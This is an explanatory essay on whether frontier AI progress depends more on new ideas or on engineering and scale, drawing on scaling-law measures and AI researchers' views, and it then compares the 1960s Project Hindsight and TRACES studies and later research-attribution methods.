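# Is frontier AI progress limited by new ideas or by engineering and scale?

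## What is meant by new ideas, engineering and scale

AI systems have improved quickly since about 2012. Over the same period, researchers found better methods, engineers learned to make those methods work on large machines, and companies spent far more on computing power and data. People who study the field disagree about how much each of these contributed and which now limits further progress. The answer matters for forecasts, because companies can schedule chip purchases but not discoveries, and for policy, because the United States restricts the export of AI chips. A similar dispute arose outside AI in the 1960s, when two official American studies, Project Hindsight and TRACES, traced technologies back to their origins and reached opposite conclusions about the value of pure research.

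### Units for measuring progress

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. Training means adjusting the parameters until the predictions fit a body of data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of training. During pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and at least tens of thousands of specialised chips. During post-training, they refine the model, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A finished model also uses computing power each time it answers a question, and developers have recently made large gains by letting models reason at length before they answer.

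Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a language model with N parameters and D tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one), this is about 6 × N × D. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues. Frontier models are the most advanced models at a given time.

Performance improves with training compute in a regular way, and researchers call a fitted formula for that regularity a scaling law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

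L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. The other two terms are the errors that come from having too few parameters and too little data, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. Returns to scale diminish steeply. If α were one third, halving the parameter term would take a model eight times as large, and halving it again would take one 64 times as large as the original.

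Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. Many authors call this "algorithmic progress", which Epoch AI considers something of a misnomer because much of the gain may come from the data.

The common unit for such savings is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the calculation:

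1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute C, add the improvement, and measure again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to match the better score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the improved model does as well as an ordinary one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5. The number depends heavily on the test. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human examples and preferences, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks. They therefore treat the unit as a rough guide to an improvement's size. A gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, because more compute tends to help with everything.

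Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute-equivalent gain, so it combines the two kinds of growth. If methods become 3 times more efficient while training compute grows 5-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and the new model should perform about as well as one that used the old methods and 15 times the old compute. Ho and colleagues took the concept from earlier studies of image recognition. The multiplication is valid only if the threefold saving is the same for small and large models. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers evidence that most measured gains may come from two changes that save more as compute grows.

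Bengio and colleagues give the standard account, in which compute, algorithms and data drive progress at the frontier. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency has improved roughly 2- to 6-fold a year, a range that rests on a single 2024 study. Datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the figures for compute and efficiency gives effective compute that grows 10- to 30-fold a year. Multiplying by dataset growth as well would count it twice, because training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This formula does not capture data *quality*, which studies have often counted under algorithms. Bengio and colleagues project 125-fold growth in training compute by 2030 in one place and about 3,000-fold in another, which correspond to three and five years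 at the fivefold rate.

### One advance, three sources

Here a new idea means a method or principle that others had not tried or had not thought worth trying. Engineering means the building, tuning and debugging that turn it into a working system. Scale means the amount of resources, namely chips, data and money, that go into the result. These categories do not match compute, algorithms and data, which are convenient because researchers can quantify them. "Algorithms" covers both a new idea and the work of making it run. For instance, Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), credits the low training cost of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to real innovations that were mostly about engineering efficiency, such as better management of the memory a model uses while it generates text.

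The transformer, the network design behind most leading models, needed new ideas, engineering and scale. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. The leading translation systems of the time were recurrent networks. Each internal state in a recurrent network depends on the one before, so the computer cannot start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth. This makes poor use of graphics processors (GPUs), whose main strength is doing many calculations at once.

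The idea was to drop recurrence and rely on self-attention alone. For each word the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the word's query with the keys of all the words in the sentence, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the whole sentence, d_k is the number of entries in each key, and softmax turns scores into weights. A recurrent layer needs more sequential steps as the sentence gets longer, while a self-attention layer needs a constant number. Earlier systems already used attention, but nearly always alongside a recurrent network, and the new idea was to use it without one.

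"Attention Is All You Need" lists in a footnote who did what, and much of the list is engineering. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models. Niki Parmar tuned and evaluated "countless model variants", while Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez worked on tensor2tensor, a new codebase that improved the results and greatly accelerated the research. Some contributions are hard to classify. Dividing the attention scores by √d_k, for example, could be called an idea or a repair. Long keys produce large scores, and the team suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where the training signal almost vanishes.

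The larger of the original transformer models, from 2017, trained for 3.5 days on one machine with eight GPUs and used about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. On English-to-German translation it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier result in the paper's comparison was 26.36, from a combination of several models that took more than three times the compute. The transformer's initial advantage therefore came from a better method rather than more compute. Spending on training then grew. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses over four million times as much compute as the original, and the transformer suited that growth because its calculations could run in parallel. The same money would probably have achieved much less with recurrent networks, so the gains from the idea and the gains from the money partly overlap and can't be fully separated.

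### Past contribution and present constraint

"Limited by" refers to the input that would speed progress most if it increased now. Evidence about what produced past gains does not settle which input that is.

In the 15-fold example, compute accounts for 59% of the growth and methods for 41%, measured on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition. If the same extra budget could buy either a further doubling of compute or, through more research, a fourfold gain in efficiency, research would be the better purchase. Methods would then be the constraint, even though compute had contributed more up to that point. Ho and colleagues found that compute contributed more than algorithms to the improvement of language models between 2012 and 2023, but this finding about past contributions does not establish which input was the constraint. An input may even contribute the most because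 it was the easiest to increase, while a scarcer input limited progress and accounted for only a small share of the growth.

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI and co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, said that some researchers in the 1990s had good ideas about neural networks, but their computers limited them to small demonstrations that convinced nobody. Anyone who traces today's systems back to that decade will credit the ideas, but in Sutskever's account the constraint at the time was compute.

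A full answer also has to specify the costs and the time period being compared. Ten per cent more chips and ten per cent more researchers do not cost the same, and a research programme may take years to produce results, while a new data centre is useful as soon as it opens. Two people who agree on all the facts can still name different constraints if they are considering different periods, such as the time until the next model or the next decade.

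### The main positions

The best-known case for computation is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling price of computing. Researchers plan as if the available computation were fixed, so they build in what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but within a few years far more computation is available, and a simpler method that can use it does better. In chess, massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, disappointing researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced systems that relied on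 knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and a similar shift occurred in computer vision.

The essay leaves room for ideas. Search and learning are themselves ideas, and Sutton advises looking for ones that keep improving as computation grows. The evidence is a handful of famous successes, with no count of the cases that went otherwise. Even in the vision example, modern networks kept convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Sutton also does not think that enlarging today's language models is enough, and in a later podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, rates them at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

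Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds a version of the scale view that applies to current models. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he stood by a 2017 memo, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and called its thesis basically the same as Sutton's. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* lists the seven things that matter on this view: compute, the quantity of data, its quality and distribution, the length of training, an objective that scales, and two technical conditions involving normalisation or conditioning. Somebody has to devise the objective and get the technical conditions right, so ideas and engineering still matter on this view.

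In November 2025 Sutskever argued that the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". By this account 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when pretraining gave companies a low-risk way to turn money into better models. But the supply of pretraining data is finite, and Sutskever doubted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Sutskever saw models generalising far worse than people as the main unsolved problem, and said that companies now outnumber ideas. Testing an idea does not always require the largest machines. For example, AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, ran on two GPUs. Sutskever granted that building the very best system takes much more compute.

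Three days later Sutskever clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). This narrows the disagreement with Amodei a good deal. Sutskever expects more compute to keep delivering progress if that means higher scores on the tasks that models already attempt, but thinks a new idea is needed if it means learning as efficiently as a person. Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion, far less than its rivals, is a bet on that view.

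Others hold that the question is a false choice because the inputs are complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of the others. In the extreme case, the scarcest input sets the pace of progress, and adding to the rest achieves nothing. In milder cases, a shortage of one input slows progress without stopping it. Amodei's essay on DeepSeek describes a pattern that fits the milder version. AI companies regularly find what he calls compute multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. With a multiplier of 2, a result that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million. Companies then spend more on training, because each dollar buys a more capable model. Amodei was arguing for tighter export controls on chips and has a stake in the conclusion, and competition between companies could also raise spending without better methods.

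The search for new methods may also depend on compute, since researchers need it for experiments as well as for the final training run. Patel asked Sutskever how a company with 50 ideas and a smaller budget would recognise the next transformer, given that the transformer became the standard design only after people had validated it at higher and higher levels of compute. Sutskever accepted this history but replied that rivals commit much of their compute to serving customers and spread the rest over many projects, and that showing that a new approach works does not require the largest possible scale. If he is right about the scale required, ideas can remain scarce even when chips are plentiful. But a lack of compute is partly responsible for the shortage of ideas if small experiments often mislead researchers about what works in large models.

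## Case tracing: Project Hindsight and TRACES

One way to compare the sources of progress is to list the advances that went into a finished technology and trace each one back to the people who made it. Two US government agencies sponsored studies of this kind in the 1960s. The Defense Department's Project Hindsight found that pure research had contributed almost nothing directly to recent weapons. TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science), a study for the National Science Foundation, found that pure research accounted for most of the events behind a group of civilian inventions.

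*Basic and Applied Research* (Kaldewey and Schauz, 2018), a history of the language of science policy, describes what economists came to call the linear model of innovation, the belief that basic research leads to applied research, which leads to new technology. If that is right, a government that wants new technology should pay scientists to follow their own questions and then wait. By the mid-1960s, unfulfilled expectations had started a critical debate in the United States about federal spending on basic research.

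### Project Hindsight

Harold Brown, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, set up Hindsight in July 1965 after several pilot studies. Chalmers Sherwin, his deputy for research and technology, had executive control, and an army colonel, Raymond Isenson, directed the work. The aim, according to the *Project Hindsight Final Report* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), was to learn which management practices made research productive and how much defence research had improved the cost-effectiveness of weapons. The Department of Defense also wanted answers to its critics. It set out to test, among other claims, whether NASA and the National Science Foundation could supply the science it needed. If they could, that would have justified cuts to the department's own research budget.

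The study covered 20 weapon systems and pieces of military equipment, seven from the pilot studies and 13 new ones. Among them were the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, torpedoes, sea mines, a howitzer, a radar, a transport aircraft, a night-vision scope and a navigation satellite. The organisers aimed for a balanced mix of equipment and, where practicable, chose systems with a comparable predecessor, because they were interested in what had changed since that predecessor. The tracing went as follows:

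1. A team of military and civilian specialists from the department examined one system's components, materials and design for science or technology that the earlier system had not used.
2. For each candidate, the team asked the current user where the knowledge had come from. The answer was a document or a person.
3. The team put the same question to that source, and repeated it until it reached the originators.
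4. It wrote up each contribution on a standard form, with the dates, the place, the cost, the funder and the reason for the work.
5. Team members agreed on which contributions to keep. Isenson then reviewed the list and rejected another 2% to 3%.

The unit of counting was the "research or exploratory development event", which this report calls a research event. It consisted of a novel idea and the work that first tested it, and it ended when somebody showed that the idea was feasible. Routine engineering within the existing state of the art did not count. One event in the history of the navigation satellite, for example, was the discovery of a way to determine a satellite's orbit from a single pass. The method measures the Doppler shift, the apparent change in the frequency of the satellite's radio signal as it moves.

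If a system's predecessor had used a cruder form of a technology, the team traced that technology back only to the predecessor's development, generally after 1945. Otherwise the team went back to about 1945. For science, the teams accepted some events from as early as 1935. Most of the systems entered service around 1960 or a few years later, so in practice the window was about 20 years.

Each team had roughly three months per system, and together they documented 710 events. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two to three times as many. The teams estimated that they had found over 95% of the events behind the sea mines but only 20% of those behind the C-141A transport aircraft.

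Of the 710 events, 91% were technology and 9%, or about 64, were science. Nearly all the science was "directed", meaning that it started from a practical problem and ended with a report to whoever had posed it. "Undirected" research, which starts from an observation of nature and ends with a report to other scientists, accounted for two events, or 0.3%, in the figures that became well known, and for 0.2% in the final report's table. Fewer than 16% of the technology events had a basis in science done since 1935. The others applied nineteenth-century theory, came out of empirical research, or were inventions that needed no scientific explanation.

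*Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson's 1967 article in *Science*, attributed improvements in weapons largely to the combined effect of many innovations rather than to any single breakthrough. The M-102 howitzer became lighter and gained about 40% in range with only five to seven innovations, or "events", while a somewhat comparable improvement from Minuteman I to Minuteman II took about 50. The final report infers that the more sophisticated the existing system, the more new knowledge a useful improvement requires. This pattern is interesting for any maturing technology, but it rests on a few paired examples.

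Every event in Hindsight contained a novel idea by definition, so the 91% does not credit engineering at the expense of ideas. Hindsight separated ideas about nature from ideas about devices, materials and processes, which makes it mainly evidence about where useful ideas came from. In 61% of events the work was aimed at a specific weapon system, and over 85% of the technology events came after a group working on applications had defined the problem.

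The count leaves out most engineering in the ordinary sense of building, tuning and debugging, but the final report gives a rough idea of how much that work cost. The median event cost about $45,000, and taking it from the first demonstration to readiness for use cost about 15 times as much. If those figures are even approximately right, testing a new idea was a small part of the total cost.

The department began work on the Bullpup missile, the C-141 and the Lance missile after receiving incorrect assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed. About 41% of Lance's events and 60% of Minuteman II's occurred after development had started. These projects needed new ideas, and the engineers learned which ones by trying to build the systems.

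### TRACES

The IIT Research Institute in Chicago carried out TRACES for the National Science Foundation and published it in two volumes in 1968. It was a direct response to the preliminary Hindsight results. The study traced the research behind recent civilian innovations, including the birth control pill and the video recorder, up to the introduction of each, with no 20-year limit on how far back it looked.

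TRACES sorted the events into three classes. Non-mission research was a search for knowledge "without special regard for its application". Mission-oriented research developed information for a specific application before anyone had begun a prototype or an engineering design. Development and application covered prototypes and engineering that led to a marketable product or process. About 70% of the events were non-mission.

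Pure (non-mission) research tended to come before mission-oriented work. Thirty years before an innovation, 30% of the non-mission events and 22% of the mission-oriented events had occurred. The figures were 70% and 38% at 20 years, and 85% and 62% at ten years. Mission-oriented work picked up sharply about 25 years before the innovation.

TRACES compared non-mission research to capital, a fund of knowledge that society draws on when it innovates. The timing is consistent with this, since applied work may have to wait until most of the underlying knowledge exists. But the timing could also reflect the deadlines that compress mission-oriented projects into fewer years, or the Second World War, which produced a surge of applied research whether or not the science was ready.

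### Why the results differed

The two studies differed in at least seven ways, most of which pushed their results apart.

| Design choice | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | About 20 years, somewhat longer for science | No fixed limit |
| Cases | Military equipment, mostly of established types | New civilian products and techniques |
| What the trace explained | Improvement over a predecessor | The first version |
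| Stopping point | Included events during the system's development | Stopped when the innovation appeared |
| Research event | A novel idea and its first test, leading to a part of the finished system | A contribution in one of three broad classes |
| Who classified it | Defense Department teams with detailed definitions and a single final reviewer | A separate team for each innovation, with looser definitions |
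| Sponsor | A department that funds research for its own use | A foundation that funds non-mission research |

A short time window lowers the measured share of pure research, because pure research takes longer to reach a product. In Hindsight's own data, the median delay between a directed science event and its use in a weapon was nine years, while some undirected events took 20 years or more.

The TRACES timing figures can be used to estimate how much the window matters. Of every 100 TRACES events, 70 were non-mission research, and a 20-year window would keep 30% of those, or 21. It would keep at least 62% of the other 30, or about 19, if development work came no earlier than mission-oriented research. Non-mission research would then make up between 41% and 53% of the remaining events. The window alone would therefore reduce the non-mission share substantially from 70%, but not nearly to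 Hindsight's 0.3%.

Hindsight's data also partly support its choice of window. The number of events falls as one goes back from about five years before development, whereas one would expect it to hold steady or rise towards the cut-off if the window had excluded a large part of the history. But nearly all the events counted are technology, so the total could fall even if pure research had clustered before the window opened, as it did in TRACES. The method may also explain some of the decline, because the tracing rule stopped many searches at the predecessor and the teams relied on old files and people's memories, both of which get worse with time.

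**Choice of cases.** A new kind of product is more likely to depend on a recent discovery than a new model of an existing one. TRACES studied new kinds of products, which raised the share of pure research in its results, and its cases look almost as if somebody had picked them to show science leading to innovation. Hindsight mostly studied missiles, mines and guns that had predecessors, which lowered its share. Hindsight found that improvements come from many small contributions, but its final report concedes that this would probably not hold for the first atomic bomb, where a few discoveries by Einstein, Fermi and other physicists account for the result.

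**First versions or improvements.** Hindsight counted only what each system added to its predecessor, which left out the science already in the predecessor and pushed the results further towards technology. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that if the teams had counted every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law, the total would have far exceeded the number of recent events. It added that undirected science had been of "immense value" over 50 years or more.

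The same rule partly explains another well-known result. Sherwin and Isenson reported that only 10% of the innovations in the newer weapons had existed when engineers designed the earlier ones. But when both systems used a technology, the teams did not look for events that predated the earlier system.

Subtraction is still the right procedure for a manager deciding what to fund next in an existing line of weapons, but it doesn't explain why missiles exist at all. Anyone tracing AI progress has a similar choice between explaining how one model improved on the last and explaining where language models came from.

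Science may matter mostly before the first version of a technology exists, and engineering mostly afterwards. If so, the effect of a longer window depends on when the study takes place. Tracing back 50 years from 1967 would have reached some of the earliest advances in engines and aircraft design, and would probably have shown a large contribution from science. The same window from 2014 would have covered half a century of heavily funded engineering, and the results might have resembled Hindsight's. This is a conjecture, and nobody seems to have run the comparison.

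**Stopping point.** TRACES ended each history when the innovation appeared, so it left out later engineering work that made the product cheaper or more reliable. This omission raises the non-mission share. Hindsight included the many events that occurred while engineers were developing the system. If a product's introduction were followed by as many engineering events as there were events of all kinds before it, the 70% non-mission share in TRACES would fall to 35%. Also applying a 20-year window, which removes only early events, would lower it to about 14% or 15%.

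Much research has a practical purpose but no particular device in view. Hindsight's definitions put such work with directed research or technology. The TRACES definition of mission-oriented research required a "specific application", so a strict reader could classify the same work as non-mission.

The transistor shows how much this can change the numbers. Hindsight counted eight events in its history and classed them all as directed research because they took place at Bell Telephone Laboratories, a company laboratory with practical aims. If the teams had called them undirected, the undirected total would have risen from two events to ten, or 1.4% of all events. Treating all of Hindsight's science as non-mission gives 9%. Adding the 27% of events that Hindsight called generic technology, such as general-purpose transistors and rocket propellants, which served whole classes of weapons, gives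 36%. That stretches the meaning of "non-mission" a long way, but it is more than twice the 14% or 15% that TRACES might have reported with a shorter window and a later stopping point. This arithmetic is only an illustration, because it does not reclassify the events one by one, but it suggests that labels mattered at least as much as the window, which has received more attention.

Hindsight's definition of an event also left out some of the ways science reaches engineers. The final report credits undirected research with training the people who made the later advances and with producing precise instruments that engineers adopted. It also stresses the value of handbooks that put research results into usable form. None of these counted unless it led to an identifiable novelty in the weapon.

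Both headline results are percentages of the events counted, so a major discovery counts as much as a minor one. The office defended this with the example of a missile's guidance computer, in which a transistor would be of little use if the other parts were large, leaky or heavy. The example shows that the system needs all its parts, but not that they were equally hard to find or equally valuable elsewhere. The office accepted that an advance with uses in many systems must be worth more than one with a single use. Equal weighting probably understates the contribution of science in Hindsight, because the few science events it counted included general advances such as the transistor.

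Neither study had a category for scale. Hindsight recorded what each event cost and who paid, but it treated money as an input to solving a problem and did not examine whether a larger budget could have substituted for a new idea. The two studies can therefore help compare kinds of research, but they provide little evidence about scale as a source of AI progress.

The Defense Department used its own staff to classify the events because it expected contractors to run into trade secrets and get less cooperation. Weapons specialists were well placed to recognise a new alloy or guidance component, but probably less able to recognise a distant scientific source. The team that studied Minuteman II noted that companies were usually happy to document their contributions, whereas government laboratories had often changed staff and had less reason to document indirect ones. Both the staffing and the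 records therefore favoured recent, direct, technological events.

The office admitted that a second independent review would have produced somewhat different results. TRACES was more exposed to this problem, since each innovation's team classified its own events with less detailed rules than Hindsight's. Inconsistent classification could have raised or lowered the non-mission share, but the wording of the classes makes an overestimate more likely.

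Each study produced a result that suited the agency that sponsored it. The Defense Department had spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1946 and 1963, while industry and other federal agencies had spent about $6 billion. If useful knowledge had come from every source in proportion to spending, almost 40% should have come from outside the department. Hindsight found about 5%, and the preface to its final report then says that the department will keep asking for money to run broad research programmes. The National Science Foundation existed largely to support non-mission research, which Hindsight had made look useless.

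Interest does not explain everything, however. The final report warns that it supports no valid conclusions about the long-term value of undirected research. Some of the pressure on Hindsight also came from the other side. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in *Science* in 1966 that the National Science Foundation and the White House's Office of Science and Technology had expressed concern about a draft interim report. The draft called the contribution of recent undirected research "very small", while the published version said that recent science had contributed most when the effort was "oriented".

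### Replies and later assessments

Hindsight provoked what the historian Edwin Layton called "a spate of indignant letters" to *Science*. Layton, writing in 1971, thought many of them missed the point by trying to show that basic research contributed more to technology than Hindsight had allowed. He thought it more useful to ask how science and technology affect each other. He pointed to cases in TRACES where a practical project had prompted non-mission research, which then often proved crucial to the innovation.

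Hindsight contains very similar evidence. Engineers struggled to extract information from radar signals, and this led to research on filter theory that made radar much better. Noisy torpedo propellers led to studies of cavitation, the formation of bubbles in fast-moving water, which led to quieter propellers. In these cases the technology existed before anyone understood it well, and science then explained and improved it. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found only two cases in which recent science had given engineers a fundamentally different way to reach a goal: solid-state devices such as the transistor, and the thermal battery.

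On this point the two studies support each other, and both are evidence against the linear model. They also show a weakness in counting each event as either "science" or "technology". If an engineering problem prompts research that then solves it, either label leaves out the interaction that produced the event. Cutting funding for either activity because of the percentages could therefore damage both.

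The philosopher Karl Kreilkamp, who worked at the National Science Foundation, also published a scathing critique of Hindsight in 1971, "Hindsight and the Real World of Science Policy". Both the foundation and the department that produced the study had an obvious stake in the matter.

More recently, *Project Hindsight Versus Traces* (Lane, 2023) defended Hindsight as an attempt at objective analysis and accused the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit the results in advance. The chronology only partly supports this. TRACES appeared before the final Hindsight report, which was issued in October 1969 and became public in 1970. But it came two years after the interim report and a year after the article in *Science*, so the foundation was answering results that were already public.

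The charge that TRACES was unscientific is stronger. Its choice of cases favoured science, its teams had no common detailed standard, and its count ended just where engineering was likely to take over. Hindsight is much easier to check because its report includes its definitions, its standard form, summaries of its events and a chapter on its own weaknesses.

Hindsight was better documented, but its design was not neutral. By its own estimate it missed half or more of the relevant events. It also studied no control group of failures, and its time window excluded much of the research whose value was in dispute. The omission of failures matters because a failed project could still be productive. The Navaho missile never entered service, yet traces from several successful systems led back to it. By the standard that Lane applies to TRACES, Hindsight was not an objective test of pure research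 either. It is more convincing as a study of how the Defense Department improved weapons it already knew how to build.

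## How attribution methods changed after the 1960s

Hindsight and TRACES disagreed largely because each team chose its own cases, time window and definition of a research event. Later researchers tried to remove some of those choices. At first they kept the method and changed what they counted. From the 1980s, they relied more on large databases of patents and papers, and on statistical methods that could help estimate what would have happened without a particular piece of research.

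### Repairs to event counting

Battelle, a contract research organisation, completed a sequel to TRACES in 1973 with funding from the National Science Foundation. Battelle picked out "decisive" events, without which an innovation would have failed or come much later. This dealt with the objection that a simple count gives a major discovery the same weight as a minor one. But experts still had to judge which events were decisive, and the cases were again celebrated successes such as the heart pacemaker.

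In *The roles of science in technological innovation*, Gibbons and Johnston (1974) studied more ordinary cases, 30 new products from British industry, and counted pieces of information instead of events. For each technical problem that arose during development, they asked what people had needed to know and where they had found it. This method gives credit to handbooks, conversations and university training, most of which Hindsight missed. It is weaker at tracing distant origins, because an engineer who takes a figure from a handbook may not know who first measured it.

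The best-known study of this kind came from medicine. Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps feared that the government would apply Hindsight's lessons to medical research, where they thought those lessons did not hold. President Lyndon Johnson had given them some reason to worry in 1966, when he said the time had come "to zero in on the targets". In a 1976 article in *Science*, they took the ten recent advances in heart and lung medicine that experts judged most important, selected 529 key articles behind them, and sorted the articles into six categories. By their count, 62% reported basic research, and 41% had no clinical aim at the time.

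Comroe and Dripps concluded that basic research paid off "almost twice as handsomely" as all other types combined. That ratio compares numbers of articles (62 to 38) without accounting for what each type of research cost, so it isn't a rate of return. They also defined basic research broadly. According to a review by the economist Bhaven Sampat in Olson and Merrill's *Measuring the Impacts of Federal Investments in Research* (2011), their definition included research related to clinical problems as long as the aim was to understand a biological mechanism. More than a third of the "basic" articles fit that description, and Hindsight would probably have called many of them directed research.

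Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study for the intensive care of newborn babies. They found that the method, as Comroe and Dripps had reported it, was not "repeatable, reliable or valid". They instead surveyed experts to choose five major advances, then searched bibliographic databases for the research behind them. Only 2% to 21% of that research was basic. The new study covered a different field and selected its articles differently, so it does not prove Comroe and Dripps wrong about hearts and lungs, and Grant and colleagues warn against reading too much into their figures. But the result dropped from 62% to 21% or less when the field and procedure changed, which makes it a poor basis for a research budget.

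Several other studies had concluded that market demand drove innovation more than new technical possibilities did. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, objected that these studies used the word "demand" loosely. Economists use it to mean the quantity that people would buy at each price, but many of the studies counted any need that an innovation met. People need many things that nobody yet knows how to make, so a need cannot by itself explain why an innovation appeared when it did. The same objection applies to Hindsight's finding that most technology events came after somebody had defined a problem. The finding shows that a need was present, but not that a lack of needs had been limiting innovation.

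### The chain-linked model

Stephen Kline, an engineer, and the economist Nathan Rosenberg proposed a replacement for the linear model in a 1986 essay, *An Overview of Innovation*. In their chain-linked model, innovation usually begins with a design rather than with research:

1. A firm sees a possible market, and its engineers draft a product using what they already know.
2. They test the design, revise it, put it into production and sell it. Test results and customers' complaints often force them to return to an earlier stage.
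3. When they meet a problem they can't solve, they first search existing knowledge, for instance by asking colleagues or reading the literature.
4. If the answer isn't there, they turn to new research, which may take years and may fail.

Kline and Rosenberg also recognized that discoveries can lead directly to new designs, as with semiconductors, but thought this was rare. Technology helps science in return, because researchers depend on instruments that engineers build.

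In this model, research can enter at any stage, including after a product is on sale. A study that counts research only until the innovation appears will therefore miss some of it. Sampat's review gives an example from medicine, in which Heidenreich and McClellan found that doctors had often changed how they treated heart attacks before formal trials tested the changes. The trials were still valuable, partly because they showed which treatments did not work.

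The chain-linked model shows why credit for an advance is hard to divide. It is a diagram, with no equations and no estimate of how often each path occurs, so it doesn't show how much credit each contribution deserves.

### Following citations

A patent lists earlier documents, including scientific papers, that bear on whether the invention is new. Researchers can use these references to trace an invention back to earlier research without relying on the memories of the people involved. They can also start from the research and work forwards, which includes projects that led to no invention.

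Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, looked for links between patents and 365,380 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007, almost all of its grants in that period. A grant had a direct link if it produced a patent, which universities must report to the government, and an indirect link if a private company's patent cited a paper from the grant. About 8% of grants had a direct link and 31% had an indirect one. For patents on approved drugs, which are more likely to be valuable, the figures were under 1% for direct links and 5% for indirect ones. Counting only the scientists' own patents would have missed most of the effect.

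The study also compared basic with applied grants. There is no agreed definition of the two categories, so Li and colleagues used several. For most of these, they used software to match each grant's summary to standard medical keywords. Of the grants that concerned a disease, 35% led to research that a patent cited, compared with 30% of the others. Grants for research on patients did no better than the rest. Even research on simple organisms such as bacteria that didn't concern a disease led to patents almost as often as research on more complex animals.

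This result supports neither Hindsight nor TRACES. If basic research were useless to industry, patents should rarely cite it, and if it were the main source of inventions, they should cite it far more than applied work. The benefits of basic research may last longer, since grants with no focus on patients went on gaining links to approved drugs after the patient-focused grants had levelled off. A 27-year window may therefore slightly understate their value. The comparison is also per grant rather than per dollar.

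Biomedicine is unusual, however. In the company surveys that Sampat reviewed, drug makers relied on public research much more than other industries did. *The Dual Frontier* (2017), by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, covered every field, using 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. It measured the shortest chain of citations between a patent and a paper. A patent that cites a paper is at distance one, and a patent that cites only that first patent is at distance two. A chain led back to at least one paper for 61% of patents, and forward to a patent for 80% of the papers with at least one citation. The typical distance was two to four links, and the patents and papers with the shortest chains had the most influence within their own domains.

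These chains can reach back to research that Hindsight's 20-year window excluded. But long chains are weak evidence. If every document cites ten others, a patent reaches up to 1,000 documents at the third link, and a few of them are likely to be scientific papers whether or not the inventor learned anything from science.

Even direct citations can be misleading, because applicants may cite papers for legal reasons or cite more than they used. Citations also leave out much of what research contributes, such as training people whom companies later hire. And they cannot show whether a company would have reached the same invention without the cited paper.

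### Using changes in funding

To answer that last question, researchers need to compare what happened with what would have happened under different funding. Simple correlations are unreliable here. Sampat's review cites a study by Toole in which a 1% rise in NIH funding for basic research was associated with a 1.7% rise in private research spending on the same class of drugs. The public funding may have attracted private money, or both may have gone where scientists already expected progress. One remedy is to study changes in funding that have little to do with scientific promise.

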